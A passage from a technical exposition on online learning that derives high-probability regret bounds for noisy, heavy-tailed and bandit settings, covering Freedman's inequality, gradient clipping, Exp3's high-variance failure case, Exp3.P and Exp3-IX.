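This is the self-bounding step. The right-hand side grows only like √S, so S cannot be large. Since 2√(uv) ≤ u + v, the root is at most S/2 + c·ln(1/δ), and therefore

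S ≤ 2R_T + (2c + 4b/3)·ln(1/δ)

There is no √T left. Solving the quadratic instead of using this shortcut removes the factor of 2 from R_T. Kakade and Tewari's final bound, for losses between 0 and B, is

S/T ≤ R_T/T + 4·√(G²·ln(1/δ)/α)·√R_T/T + max(16G²/α, 6B)·ln(1/δ)/T

With regret of order ln T, the averaged excess loss is of order (ln T + ln(1/δ))/T.

Freedman's inequality requires a limit v fixed in advance, but c·S is random. Kakade and Tewari therefore divide the possible values of Q into a number of levels proportional to ln T, apply the inequality at each level and add up the failure probabilities. Their bound holds with probability 1 − 4·ln(T)·δ instead of 1 − δ. For a million rounds, restoring the probability to 1 − δ adds about 4 to ln(1/δ).

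*Simple and optimal high-probability bounds for strongly-convex stochastic gradient descent* (2019) calls the circular dependence a "chicken-and-egg" phenomenon and handles it with a generalized form of Freedman's inequality. Suppose that E[e^(sV_t)] ≤ e^(s²·v_t/2) for every s > 0, given the past, and that the sum of the v_t is at most a·Σ_t V_t + β for constants a and β. Then

P( Σ_t V_t ≥ x ) ≤ exp( −x² / (4ax + 8β) )

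No levels are necessary, because the assumption already allows the variance to depend on the martingale itself.

For the rain forecaster, at a failure probability of 0.001 over a million days, Azuma–Hoeffding limits the total excess loss to about 3,730, and Kakade and Tewari's theorem limits it to about 436. The forecaster also meets the conditions of the generalized inequality with v_t = (x_t − θ)², a = 1 and β = 14.8, which lowers the limit to about 60.

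The bound here must depend on ln(1/δ) rather than its square root. If θ = 1/2, it rains on all of the first n days with probability 2^(−n). The forecaster then predicts rain with certainty on n days, with an excess loss of 1/4 each day. So with probability at least δ = 2^(−n), the total excess loss is at least n/4, or about 0.36·ln(1/δ). The realised regret on such a run is still below 14.8.

*The Generalization Ability of Online Algorithms for Dependent Data* (2011) obtains similarly fast rates without requiring the data to be independent, by combining the self-bounding argument with the assumption that dependence between observations fades over time.

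### Noisy gradients

A learner may also see its gradients only with error, for instance because it estimates them from a sample of users. It then observes g_t = ∇f_t(x_t) + ξ_t, where the noise ξ_t has mean zero given the past. The proof for online gradient descent now has an extra sum of the terms V_t = ξ_t·(x* − x_t). If the set has diameter D, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives a confidence term of G·D·√(2T·ln(1/δ)), which depends on the size of the gradients even if the errors are tiny.

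Zhang, Zhang and Mo (2026), in *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization*, replace G in this term by the noise level σ. Their Theorem 1 assumes that

- the losses are α-strongly convex, with gradients no longer than G;
- the set is convex and has diameter D;
- the opponent fixes the losses in advance;
- the noise is σ-sub-Gaussian, meaning that in every direction, and given the past, its exponential moments are no larger than those of a normal variable with standard deviation σ.

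For online gradient descent with step size 1/(αt), with probability at least 1 − δ_0 − δ_1,

R_T ≤ (B²/2α)·(1 + ln T) + σD·√(2T·ln(1/δ_1))

where B = G + σ·√(2d·ln(2dT/δ_0)) and d is the dimension.

Freedman's inequality does not apply directly because sub-Gaussian noise can be unbounded. Conditioning on the event that no error is very large would bound the noise, but Zhang and colleagues note that its mean may then no longer be zero. They instead follow the Azuma–Hoeffding proof, replacing Hoeffding's lemma with the sub-Gaussian assumption. Given the past, V_t is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ·|x* − x_t|, which is at most σD, and the rest of the proof is the same.

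The improvement has a price in the first term, where B exceeds G. Relative to exact gradients, the added cost is

( Gσ·√(2d·ln(2dT/δ_0)) + dσ²·ln(2dT/δ_0) )·(1 + ln T)/α

Zhang and colleagues' experiments use d = 5, α = 1, D = 2 and G = 3. With these settings, σ = 0.15, a million rounds and a total failure probability of 0.001 split equally, the first term rises from 67 to 209 and the noise term is about 1,170, whereas the Azuma–Hoeffding term would be 22,300. With σ = 3, as large as G, the new bound is about 41,300, which is worse than the Azuma–Hoeffding bound. Zhang and colleagues describe the theorem as a refinement for small noise, not a uniform improvement.

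Bounds on expected regret could already use σ in place of G. For smooth convex losses and independent inputs, *Optimal Distributed Online Prediction Using Mini-Batches* (Dekel, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues, 2010) states a bound with leading term σD·√(2T), where D is the diameter. The noise term in Theorem 1 is this expression multiplied by √(ln(1/δ_1)).

But a noise term of order √T is out of proportion to a main term of order ln T, and Zhang and colleagues' simulations suggest that it is too pessimistic. They ran each configuration 10,000 times, and at σ/G = 0.05 the 95th percentile of the regret grew like ln T. Their proof loses the difference when it replaces |x* − x_t| by D in every round, although the learner approaches a good point as it goes on. They do give a second bound, for independent and identically distributed losses, that exploits this and has no √T. It limits the random variance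 with Markov's inequality, however, and so pays a factor of 1/√δ_1, which is 45 at δ_1 = 0.0005. (The paper also has a lower bound for bandit feedback, where the confidence cost is linear in ln(1/δ).)

### Letting the curvature absorb the noise

Ye (2026), in *Logarithmic High-Probability Regret for Strongly Convex Online Convex Optimization*, removes the √T term in a setting with less information. The learner sees no gradients at all, only the value of each loss at two points. It draws a random direction z_t of length 1, evaluates the loss a small distance h on either side of x_t, and forms the estimate

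g_t = d·[ f_t(x_t + h·z_t) − f_t(x_t − h·z_t) ]/(2h)·z_t

On average, the two-value estimate equals the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of f_t. Because both values come from the same function, they differ by at most 2hG, so the estimate's length is at most dG for any h. An estimate from a single value is also divided by h, but that value doesn't generally shrink with h, so the estimate can grow like 1/h.

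Agarwal, Dekel and Xiao had proved expected regret of order ln T for this method in 2010 and asked whether a high-probability bound of the same order was possible. Their own high-probability argument used Azuma–Hoeffding and produced a √T. Ye's proof uses a step size of 2/(αt), twice the usual one. Squared distances then no longer cancel exactly, and the regret bound keeps a negative term

−(α/4)·Σ_t |x_t − x*|²

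The noise has conditional variance at most d·G²·|x_t − x*|², so Q is at most dG² times the same sum of squared distances. Applying the fixed-s form of Freedman's inequality, with s small enough, limits the noise to

(α/4)·Σ_t |x_t − x*|² + (4dG²/α + 2(d + 1)GD)·ln(e/δ)

where D is now the radius of a ball that contains the set. The two sums cancel, and only the term with ln(e/δ) survives. The idea is close to Kakade and Tewari's, but the noise is paid for by the curvature of the losses instead of by the regret.

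The regret is then of order (dG²/α)·(ln T + ln(1/δ)) + dGD·ln(1/δ), plus a term of order ln T that depends on the shape of the set. Ye counts the average loss at the two evaluated points as the learner's loss. The bound holds for a comparison point fixed in advance, so it doesn't directly cover the best point in hindsight against an adaptive opponent, which depends on the learner's random directions. To cover it, Ye places a fine grid over the set and takes a union bound. This adds about d·ln(3T) to ln(1/δ), which is about 75 in five dimensions over a million rounds. Realised regret is still logarithmic in T, but it grows with d² instead of d.

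The same change of step size works for Zhang and colleagues' noisy gradients. Their noise has sub-Gaussian parameter σ·|x_t − x*|, and the opponent fixes the losses in advance, so x* does not depend on the noise. Repeating the argument gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T ≤ Σ_t |g_t|²/(αt) + (2σ²/α)·ln(1/δ)

In the numerical example with σ = 0.15, the first term is at most about 418 and the second is about 0.3. Doubling the step doubles the first term, but the noise term of 1,170 is no longer present.

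### Heavy tails

All the bounds so far need noise whose large values are exponentially rare. Weaker assumptions bound only a moment of the noise, the mean of |ξ_t|^p for some p between 1 and 2. The variance is finite when p = 2 but may be infinite when p < 2.

Aggarwal (2026), in *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, studies convex losses, not necessarily strongly convex, with E|ξ_t|^p ≤ σ^p in every round. The main results concern a comparator that moves over time. For a fixed one, the best possible expected regret is of order GD·√T + σD·T^(1/p). The high-probability bound multiplies the noise part by a power of 1/δ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

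R_T ≤ C·GD·√T + C′·σD·T^(1/p)·δ^(−1/p)

where C is a numerical constant and C′ depends only on p. The proof bounds the p-th moment of the total effect of the noise and applies Markov's inequality to its p-th power. The table compares the resulting factor with the one for sub-Gaussian noise.

| δ | √(ln(1/δ)) | δ^(−1/p), p = 2 | δ^(−1/p), p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 10 | 22 |
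| 0.001 | 2.6 | 32 | 100 |

No learner can improve on the bound that Markov's inequality gives here, although the inequality is often loose. Aggarwal proves that for every learner and every δ up to 0.1, there is a problem in which, with probability at least 2δ, the regret is at least 1/240 of the smaller of GDT and σD·T^(1/p)·δ^(−1/p).

The construction puts all the noise in a few bad runs, which occur with probability 10δ. In a good run the learner sees exact gradients. In each round of a bad run, it sees the true gradient multiplied by about 2T with probability about 1/(2T), and zero otherwise. The observations are still right on average, but in about 60% of bad runs the learner sees only zeros and has to guess which end of the set is better. Bad runs become rarer as δ shrinks and contribute less to the mean of |ξ_t|^p, so the losses can be steeper without breaking the moment condition.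 Even finite variance does not help, because the noise affects all rounds of a bad run together and cannot average out.

Independent noise can also make regret vary widely between runs if the learner takes no precautions. In Aggarwal's simulations, the learner minimizes |x − 1/2| on the interval from −1 to 1 over 65,536 rounds, with independent noise drawn from Student's t-distribution, whose tails are heavier at fewer degrees of freedom. AdaGrad, a form of gradient descent whose steps shrink as squared gradients accumulate, had a mean regret of 393 at 3 degrees of freedom, and the standard errors over 50 runs imply a standard deviation of about 2. At 1.1 degrees of freedom, the mean was 6,467 and the standard deviation about 6,100. A single extreme gradient can make all of AdaGrad's later steps tiny and leave it stuck far from the best point.

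### Clipping

The usual precaution is clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a threshold τ to length τ and keeps its direction. Clipping bounds the noise, so Freedman's inequality applies, but it also biases the gradients. Suppose that in every round the mean of |g_t|^p, conditional on the past, is at most M^p. Three effects then add to the regret.

1. The clipped gradient has mean squared length at most τ^(2−p)·M^p, so the variance term in Freedman's inequality is of order D·√(T·τ^(2−p)·M^p·ln(1/δ)).
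2. The jump term is of order D·τ·ln(1/δ).
3. The part that clipping removes has mean length at most M^p/τ^(p−1), which over T rounds adds at most D·T·M^p/τ^(p−1).

A low threshold raises the third cost and a high one raises the second. With τ = M·(T/ln(1/δ))^(1/p), all three are of order

D·M·T^(1/p)·(ln(1/δ))^(1−1/p)

At p = 2 this bound is D·M·√(T·ln(1/δ)), the same form as for bounded noise. At p = 1.5 and δ = 0.001, the factor of 100 in the table falls to 1.9. The threshold τ depends on δ, so the bound holds only for the δ chosen in advance. Setting τ = M·T^(1/p) instead gives a bound that holds for all δ, but its confidence term is linear in ln(1/δ). Exp3.P has the same tradeoff.

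The added assumption is that the moment bound holds given everything that happened before. Aggarwal's moment condition averages over all runs, so a bad run can violate the conditional version in every round. Clipping cannot help in such a run, because it does not change observations that are all zero. The learner also has to know M and p, or at least bounds on them, to set the clipping threshold.

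Aggarwal describes several published methods of this kind. Gorbunov and colleagues clip gradients in an accelerated method and obtain high-probability guarantees for noise with bounded second moments. Yang, Lu and Wang (2025) assume bounded conditional p-th moments and smooth losses, and their regret against the sequence of per-round best points is of order

T^((p+1)/(2p))·( 1 + C_T + ln(1/δ) )

where C_T measures how far those points move. The dependence on δ is logarithmic, but the dependence on T is worse than Aggarwal's. If the best point never moves, p = 2 and T = 10^6, then T^(3/4) is about 31,600 and √T is 1,000. Ignoring constants, the clipped bound is the smaller of the two only when δ is below about 6·10^−6.

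## Partial feedback: small expected regret with linear losses in some runs

Under bandit feedback, the learner cannot run Hedge because it sees only the loss of the action it chose. Exp3, the standard algorithm for this setting, runs Hedge on estimates of the losses. Its expected regret over T rounds is still of order √T, but on some loss sequences its realised regret is at least T/4 in a fixed share of runs, however large T is. In those runs, a single unlucky draw gives the best action an estimated loss far above its true loss.

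### Exp3

Exp3 goes back to work by Auer and colleagues in 1995. It keeps an estimated total loss L̂(i) for each of the K actions, all starting at 0, and repeats these steps:

1. Compute Hedge's probabilities from the estimates: p_t(i) = e^(−η·L̂(i)) / Σ_j e^(−η·L̂(j)).
2. Draw an action I_t with these probabilities and observe its loss ℓ_t(I_t).
3. Add ℓ_t(I_t)/p_t(I_t) to L̂(I_t), and leave the other estimates alone.

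So the estimate of ℓ_t(i) is ℓ̂_t(i) = ℓ_t(i)/p_t(i) if the learner took action i, and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the probability makes up for the rounds in which the learner took something else. Given the past, the mean of the estimate is

p_t(i)·ℓ_t(i)/p_t(i) + (1 − p_t(i))·0 = ℓ_t(i)

so it is unbiased. Its variance is

p_t(i)·(ℓ_t(i)/p_t(i))² − ℓ_t(i)² = ℓ_t(i)²·(1 − p_t(i))/p_t(i)

which is of order 1/p_t(i). If an action has loss 1 and probability 0.01, the estimate is 100 in one round out of a hundred and 0 in the rest, and its variance is 99.

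The regret bound follows the same route as Hedge's. Each round multiplies the total weight by Σ_i p_t(i)·e^(−η·ℓ̂_t(i)). Hoeffding's lemma no longer helps, since an estimate can be as large as 1/p_t(i), but e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 holds for every x ≥ 0. Two identities do the rest. The weighted sum Σ_i p_t(i)·ℓ̂_t(i) is exactly the loss ℓ_t(I_t) that the learner incurred, and Σ_i p_t(i)·ℓ̂_t(i)² is at most Σ_i ℓ̂_t(i). The result holds in every run and for every action i:

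Σ_t ℓ_t(I_t) ≤ L̂(i) + ln K/η + (η/2)·Σ_j L̂(j)

where the estimates are those after round T. Taking means replaces each estimate by the true total loss, which is at most T, so the pseudo-regret is at most ln K/η + ηKT/2. The best learning rate, η = √(2·ln K/(KT)), gives

pseudo-regret ≤ √(2KT·ln K)

For 10 actions and a million rounds, the bound is 6,786, whereas Hedge's main term was 1,073. Seldin describes the price of seeing one loss instead of all K as a factor of √K. (The remaining factor of 2 comes from the cruder inequality.)

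The inequality we had before taking expectations also shows what can go wrong in a single run. The learner's loss is never much more than the best action's *estimated* loss, unless some other estimate is enormous. But if the best action's estimated loss is too high, the learner's loss can be far more than that action's true loss.

### Two arms

Pogodin and Lattimore (2019), in *On First-Order Bounds, Variance and Gap-Dependent Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*, constructed a sequence of losses on which this happens. There are two arms (actions), and the opponent fixes all the losses in advance.

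| | Loss per round, first half | Loss per round, second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | α | 0 | αT/2 |
| Arm 2 | 0 | 1 | T/2 |

The constant α is at most 1/2, so arm 1 is the better arm and its total loss is at most T/4. A learner that plays arm 2 in every round of the second half loses T/2 there, so its regret is at least T/4.

Exp3 correctly moves to arm 2 in the first half. In the second half, arm 2's estimated loss grows by about 1 per round while arm 1's stays the same, and Exp3 returns to arm 1 once the two estimates are close. It never returns if arm 1's estimate at the halfway point is too high for the gap to close in T/2 rounds.

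Arm 2 has no losses in the first half, so its estimate stays at 0 and the probability of arm 1 is 1/(1 + e^(η·L̂(1))). Each play of arm 1 adds α/p to L̂(1), where p is the current probability. That makes p smaller and the next addition larger. The probability therefore depends only on how many times the learner has played arm 1. The opponent can calculate the whole sequence of probabilities beforehand from η and α. It needs to know the algorithm and the horizon, but not the draws.

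### One run in numbers

With a million rounds, for example, η = 0.000833. The opponent picks α just below 1/2 so that the sequence of probabilities includes the value one in a million. This α is close enough to 1/2 that we can use 1/2 in the arithmetic.

| Average round | Plays of arm 1 so far | Estimated loss of arm 1 | Probability of arm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2,700 | 1,000 | 1,370 | 0.24 |
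| 19,300 | about 1,668 | 9,640 | 1 in 3,050 |
| 22,300 | one more | 11,160 | 1 in 10,900 |
| 33,200 | one more | 16,590 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

An arm with probability p is played once every 1/p rounds on average, and each play adds α/p to its estimated loss, so the estimate still grows by α per round on average, as it should. But the next play of arm 1 will add 500,000 to its estimated loss.

About 467,000 rounds of the first half remain, and in each the learner plays arm 1 with probability one in a million. The chance that it plays arm 1 at least once in those rounds is 1 − e^(−0.467), or about 37%. If it does, arm 1's estimated loss jumps to 516,600, although its true loss over the whole first half is 250,000, and the probability of playing arm 1 drops to e^(−430).

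In the second half, arm 2 loses 1 in every round, but after 500,000 rounds its estimate is still about 16,600 below arm 1's. Even in the last round, the learner has only a one-in-a-million chance of playing arm 1, and the chance that it plays arm 1 at all in the second half is about 0.1%. The learner loses about 835 in the first half and 500,000 in the second, while arm 1 loses 250,000 in total, so the regret is about 250,800.

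In the other 63% of runs, the draw does not happen. Arm 1's estimate is still 16,590 halfway through. Arm 2's estimate exceeds it after roughly 16,590 more rounds, and the learner moves to arm 1, which now has zero loss. The learner's total loss is about 17,400, far less than that of either arm, because it played each arm mostly in the half where that arm was good. The regret is about −232,600.

The estimate is unbiased, so its mean at half-time must be 250,000. But 37% of 516,600 plus 63% of 16,590 is only about 203,000. The missing 47,000 comes from further plays of arm 1 after its probability has fallen to e^(−430). These plays will never occur in practice, but each would add an astronomically large amount to the estimate. Unbiasedness guarantees very little about a single run when part of the mean comes from such events.

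Freedman's inequality doesn't help here either. At p = 10^(−6) the conditional variance of arm 1's estimate is 250,000 per round. Over 467,000 rounds the variances add up to about 1.2·10^11, whose square root is about 340,000, and a single jump can be 500,000.

The outcome depends strongly on α. If the probability before the critical play were 10^(−5), the play would very likely happen, but it would raise the estimate only to about 64,000, and the learner would return to arm 1 early in the second half. At 10^(−8), the play would almost certainly not happen in the first half. The construction is thus a worst case designed for one algorithm with one learning rate, but a guarantee against every fixed opponent has to cover such cases.

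### The theorem and its proof

Pogodin and Lattimore prove that such an α exists for every sufficiently long horizon. Their theorem says that there is a constant c > 0, which depends on the algorithm but not on T, such that for all large T some two-armed problem has

P( R_T ≥ T/4 ) ≥ c

They aim for a half-time estimate λ of about 1.5·T, three times as high as in the example, which makes it easier to prove that the learner never returns. The proof has three parts.

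- **Choosing α.** Let L̂_s be the estimate of arm 1 after s plays. It changes continuously with α, so by the intermediate value theorem the opponent can choose α such that L̂_s equals λ for some s.
- **Reaching λ by half-time.** Almost all of the s plays come early. With probability at least 1/2, they fit into the first T/4 rounds. A bounded number κ of plays is left, each with a probability of order 1/T, and the chance that they all fall in the next T/4 rounds does not shrink to zero as T grows. (In the numerical example κ is 1.)
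- **Staying away.** Once the estimate has reached λ, the probability of arm 1 is at most c₁/T in each later round, for some constant c₁. Over T/2 rounds, the learner therefore avoids arm 1 altogether with probability at least about e^(−c₁/2).

The variance of the regret is then of order T². Expected regret is at most of order √T, but the realised regret is at least T/4 with probability at least c, so the variance is at least about c·T²/16. T² is the largest possible order, since regret always lies between −T and T. In the example, the standard deviation of the regret is about 234,000, almost a quarter of the horizon.

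### How the expected regret stays small

The theorem does not contradict Exp3's regret bound, which for two arms and a million rounds is 1,665. The mean regret in the example is

0.37·250,800 − 0.63·232,600 ≈ −52,000

(with unrounded probabilities), well within the bound. The runs in which the learner abandons arm 1 for good have regret of order T, but the runs in which it switches at the right time have negative regret of the same order, which more than cancels it. The same cancellation occurs with the coin-toss learner of the first section, but here it affects the standard algorithm at its recommended learning rate.

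Because the regret can be negative, Markov's inequality cannot be used with the bound on the mean to limit the probability of large regret. The inequality does apply to the positive part of the regret, but the mean of that part is about 94,000.

Linear losses in some runs are acceptable to someone who runs the learner on thousands of separate problems and adds up the losses, because the good runs offset the bad ones. But someone who runs it once has more than a one in three chance of losing twice as much as the best arm. For this reason, *Bias no more* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2020) calls Exp3 "a clearly undesirable choice in practice."

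### Which algorithms are covered

The theorem is about a family of algorithms called follow the regularised leader. In each round, they choose the probabilities p that minimize

Σ_i p(i)·L̂(i) + (1/η)·Σ_i f(p(i))

where the first sum favours arms with low estimated losses and the convex function f, the regulariser, keeps the probabilities from becoming too extreme. Taking f(p) = p·(ln p − 1), the negative entropy, gives Exp3. Taking f(p) = −2√p, a form of Tsallis entropy, gives INF, an algorithm by Audibert and Bubeck whose expected regret is of order √(KT), without Exp3's factor of √(ln K). The log barrier is f(p) = −ln p.

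The theorem applies if the probability of playing the trailing arm is at most of order 1/T at every gap g proportional to T, where g is the difference between the two estimated losses. The learner may then go T/2 rounds without playing that arm. The table below gives the approximate probabilities for two arms and a large gap. Its last column gives the approximate standard deviation of the regret on the losses of the numerical example, with the same η for all three methods.

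| Regulariser | Probability of trailing arm | At g = 100,000 | Standard deviation of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy (Exp3) | e^(−ηg) | 7·10^(−37) | 234,000 |
| Tsallis entropy (INF) | 1/(1 + ηg)² | 1 in 7,100 | 43,000 |
| Log barrier | 1/(1 + ηg) | 1 in 84 | 3,600 |

With η of order 1/√T and g of order T, ηg is of order √T. Exp3's probability is then exponentially small. INF's is of order 1/T, so it "just barely" meets the condition, as Pogodin and Lattimore put it. The log barrier's probability is of order 1/√T, which is too large for the theorem to apply.

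INF therefore also has quadratic variance, but the theorem does not determine how large the effect is. The constant c depends on the algorithm, and the proof's lower bound on it becomes very small if κ is large. The proof's limit on κ is above 64. In the table, INF's standard deviation is about 4% of the horizon, less than a fifth of Exp3's but still 43 times √T. A regret of T/4 would require arm 1's estimate to reach twice its mean, which is about six standard deviations away. The figures for INF and the log barrier come from adding up the variances α²/p over the first half, with the estimate close to its mean, which is reasonable because a single play changes the estimate by only a small fraction in these two algorithms.

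Adding uniform random play to Exp3 does not fully solve the problem. If there is enough of it to keep every probability above order 1/√T, each round's loss estimate has variance of at most order √T, and the sum over T rounds has variance of up to order T^(3/2). Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi conclude that even then very little can be said about how closely the regret concentrates. In the example, a floor of 0.001 on arm 1's probability would give its estimated total loss halfway through the run a standard deviation of about 11,000, compared with a √T of 1,000.

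### The log barrier and changing learning rates

Pogodin and Lattimore only speculate that the log barrier is more stable. The table supports this for one sequence of losses, but an opponent could choose another that exploits the log barrier. Lee and colleagues come closest to settling the question. They use the log barrier with ordinary unbiased estimates and prove a high-probability regret bound of order √(KT·ln(K/δ)), up to further logarithmic factors, even against an adaptive opponent. However, their algorithm also keeps every probability above 1/T and raises an arm's learning rate whenever its probability falls below a threshold, so that the learner detects sooner when a rarely chosen arm improves. Their proof depends on the rising rates, so it does not cover the log barrier with a fixed rate.

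Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, also prove a high-probability result for the log barrier. When two players with opposed interests each learn from bandit feedback, the amount an opponent could gain by exploiting their current strategies after t rounds shrinks like t^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. This result does not bound a learner's regret against arbitrary losses, and that question appears to be open for the fixed-rate algorithm.

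The theorem also assumes a constant learning rate. A learner that does not know T has to lower its rate over time, typically like 1/√t, and other learners adjust it to the losses they observe. Pogodin and Lattimore believe the result carries over if the condition on the trailing arm's probability holds at every round t, but they say the proof becomes "significantly more delicate" and do not give one. Later work on INF with decreasing rates has focused on the mean. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates* (2025), for example, bounds the expected regret against arbitrary losses and the pseudo-regret against stochastic ones. Neither bound rules out a variance of order T².

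Pogodin and Lattimore also leave open whether some version of INF can combine its expected regret of order √(KT) with logarithmic expected regret on stochastic losses and a variance that grows linearly in T. Such a variance would keep the typical deviation at order √T, as under full feedback. Most algorithms that achieve high-probability bounds, including Exp3.P and Neu's Exp3-IX, use slightly biased estimates to get a much smaller variance.

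## Algorithms with high-probability bounds and the origin of ln(1/δ)/√T

Exp3 can have high regret when it greatly overestimates the loss of an action it rarely plays. The two standard remedies, Exp3.P and Exp3-IX, deliberately bias the loss estimates of rarely played actions downward, by an amount controlled by a parameter of order 1/√T. With probability at least 1 − δ, the remaining overestimate is at most of order ln(K/δ) divided by that parameter. This adds a term of order √T·ln(1/δ) to the regret, or ln(1/δ)/√T to the average regret.

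### Exp3.P

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire published Exp3.P in 2002. It works with rewards, r_t(i) = 1 − ℓ_t(i), and adds two things to Exp3.

One approach adds a bonus to the reward estimates. The learner estimates r_t(i) by r̃_t(i) = (r_t(i) + β)/p_t(i) if it took action i, and by r̃_t(i) = β/p_t(i) if it did not. The mean of r̃_t(i) is r_t(i) + β/p_t(i), so the estimate is too high on average for every action, and the excess is largest for the actions with the lowest probabilities.

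The other is forced exploration. In a share ε of the rounds, the learner ignores its estimates and draws an action uniformly at random. If w_t(i) is the probability that exponential weights would give to action i, then

p_t(i) = (1 − ε)·w_t(i) + ε/K

The bonus is proportional to 1/p because the variance of the unbiased estimate is too. Let D_t be the true reward of action i minus its unbiased estimate. Given the past, D_t has mean zero and variance at most 1/p_t(i), and it never exceeds 1. Since e^x ≤ 1 + x + x² for x ≤ 1, every β ≤ 1 satisfies

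E[e^(βD_t)] ≤ 1 + β²/p_t(i) ≤ e^(β²/p_t(i))

The difference r_t(i) − r̃_t(i) is D_t minus the bonus, and the bonus cancels the right-hand side exactly, so the mean of e^(β(r_t(i) − r̃_t(i))) is at most 1. Multiplying over the rounds, applying Markov's inequality and taking a union bound over the actions gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every action i,

Σ_t r_t(i) − Σ_t r̃_t(i) ≤ ln(K/δ)/β

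This is the fixed-s form of Freedman's inequality with s = β. The bonuses pay for the variance, and ln(1/δ)/s remains.

The bonuses have a cost elsewhere. The learner's average bonus in a round is Σ_i p_t(i)·β/p_t(i) = βK, which adds βKT to the regret. The full bound that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove is

R_T ≤ βKT + εT + (1 + β)·ηKT + ln(K/δ)/β + ln K/η

Increasing β reduces ln(K/δ)/β but increases βKT. A learner that knows δ can balance the two terms with β = √(ln(K/δ)/(KT)), which gives the fixed-δ bound quoted in the first section. Setting β = √(ln K/(KT)) does not require δ, but it multiplies ln(1/δ) by √(KT/ln K), as in the all-δ bound.

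The algorithm forces exploration because, with rewards, the regret proof for exponential weights requires η·r̃_t(i) ≤ 1. An estimate can be as large as (1 + β)/p_t(i), so no probability may fall below (1 + β)·η. For 10 actions and a million rounds, the recommended ε is about 0.005, so the learner draws uniformly at random in about 5,040 rounds. Neu points out that this exploration makes regret grow at a steady rate even after the learner has found the good actions, and that algorithms of this type tend to perform poorly even on very simple problems.

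### Exp3-IX

Neu's algorithm has no forced exploration. It is Exp3 with a single change, in the estimate of the loss:

ℓ̃_t(i) = ℓ_t(i)/(p_t(i) + γ) if the learner took action i, and 0 otherwise

IX stands for implicit exploration. *Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations* (Kocák, Neu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the estimate for learners that also see the losses of some actions they didn't choose. Neu later showed that it also gives high-probability bounds.

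The mean of ℓ̃_t(i) is ℓ_t(i)·p_t(i)/(p_t(i) + γ), which is slightly below the true loss ℓ_t(i) for common actions and far below it for rare ones. The table shows the effect on an action with loss 1 when γ = 0.00034, the recommended value for 10 actions and a million rounds.

| Probability of the action | Exp3's estimate when played | Exp3-IX's estimate when played | Mean of Exp3-IX's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
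| 0.1 | 10 | 9.97 | 0.997 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 747 | 0.75 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 2,940 | 0.003 |

No estimate can exceed 1/γ. Once the learner rarely plays an action, that action's estimated loss barely grows, so its weight stops falling, and the learner returns to it soon after the alternatives get worse.

In the two-armed problem of the previous section, a single play could add 500,000 to Exp3's estimate of the better arm's loss. For Exp3-IX with the same learning rate and γ = η/2, a play adds at most about 1,200. Halfway through the run, the arm's estimated loss is roughly 15,000, within a few thousand, and the learner returns to the arm early in the second half in almost every run. Exp3-IX's regret is about −230,000, which Exp3 achieved only in its lucky runs.

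### Why the estimates rarely exceed the true losses

Neu's key lemma limits the overestimation. With probability at least 1 − δ, every action i satisfies

Σ_t ( ℓ̃_t(i) − ℓ_t(i) ) ≤ ln(K/δ)/(2γ)

For the proof, fix an action i and let ℓ̂_t(i) be Exp3's unbiased estimate. The first step compares the two estimates. When the learner plays i, replacing γ by γ·ℓ_t(i) in the denominator can only raise the estimate, because ℓ_t(i) ≤ 1. Therefore

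ℓ̃_t(i) ≤ ℓ_t(i)/(p_t(i) + γ·ℓ_t(i)) = (1/2γ)·z/(1 + z/2), where z = 2γ·ℓ̂_t(i)

The inequality z/(1 + z/2) ≤ ln(1 + z) for all z ≥ 0 implies that 2γ·ℓ̃_t(i) ≤ ln(1 + 2γ·ℓ̂_t(i)). When the learner plays an action other than i, both sides are 0.

The second step takes exponentials, which removes the logarithm, and then the mean given the past:

E[e^(2γ·ℓ̃_t(i))] ≤ E[1 + 2γ·ℓ̂_t(i)] = 1 + 2γ·ℓ_t(i) ≤ e^(2γ·ℓ_t(i))

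So the small bias is enough to control the exponential of an estimate that can be as large as 1/γ, and the result has no variance term.

The third step follows the running total

Z_t = exp( 2γ·Σ_{s≤t} ( ℓ̃_s(i) − ℓ_s(i) ) )

By the second step, the mean of Z_t given the past is at most Z_{t−1}. A process with this property is a supermartingale. It starts at Z_0 = 1, so the mean of Z_T is at most 1, and Markov's inequality gives

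P( Σ_t ( ℓ̃_t(i) − ℓ_t(i) ) > ln(1/δ′)/(2γ) ) ≤ δ′

Setting δ′ = δ/K and taking a union bound over the K actions completes the proof. The opponent may be adaptive, since the proof only requires that the loss in round t not depend on the draw in round t. Neu notes that the two larger quantities in the first step, ℓ/(p + γℓ) and ln(1 + 2γℓ/p)/(2γ), would also work as estimates.

The result is linear in ln(1/δ) because of the exponent 2γ. In the proof of the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, one can choose the best exponent for each δ, but here the second step works only for exponents up to about 2γ. For a loss of 1 and small γ, that step fails at any noticeably larger exponent when the action's probability is a moderate multiple of γ. The learner fixes γ before the first round, so one cannot raise the exponent afterwards to suit a smaller δ.

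### From the lemma to the regret

The inequality for exponential weights holds for any non-negative estimates. Write L̃(i) for the total estimated loss of action i and L(i) for its total true loss. In every run, and for every action j,

Σ_t Σ_i p_t(i)·ℓ̃_t(i) ≤ L̃(j) + ln K/η + (η/2)·Σ_t Σ_i p_t(i)·ℓ̃_t(i)²

Because p/(p + γ) = 1 − γ/(p + γ), the inner sum on the left equals ℓ_t(I_t) − γ·Σ_i ℓ̃_t(i), the learner's realised loss minus a small correction. On the right, p_t(i)·ℓ̃_t(i) is at most 1, so p_t(i)·ℓ̃_t(i)² is at most ℓ̃_t(i). Therefore

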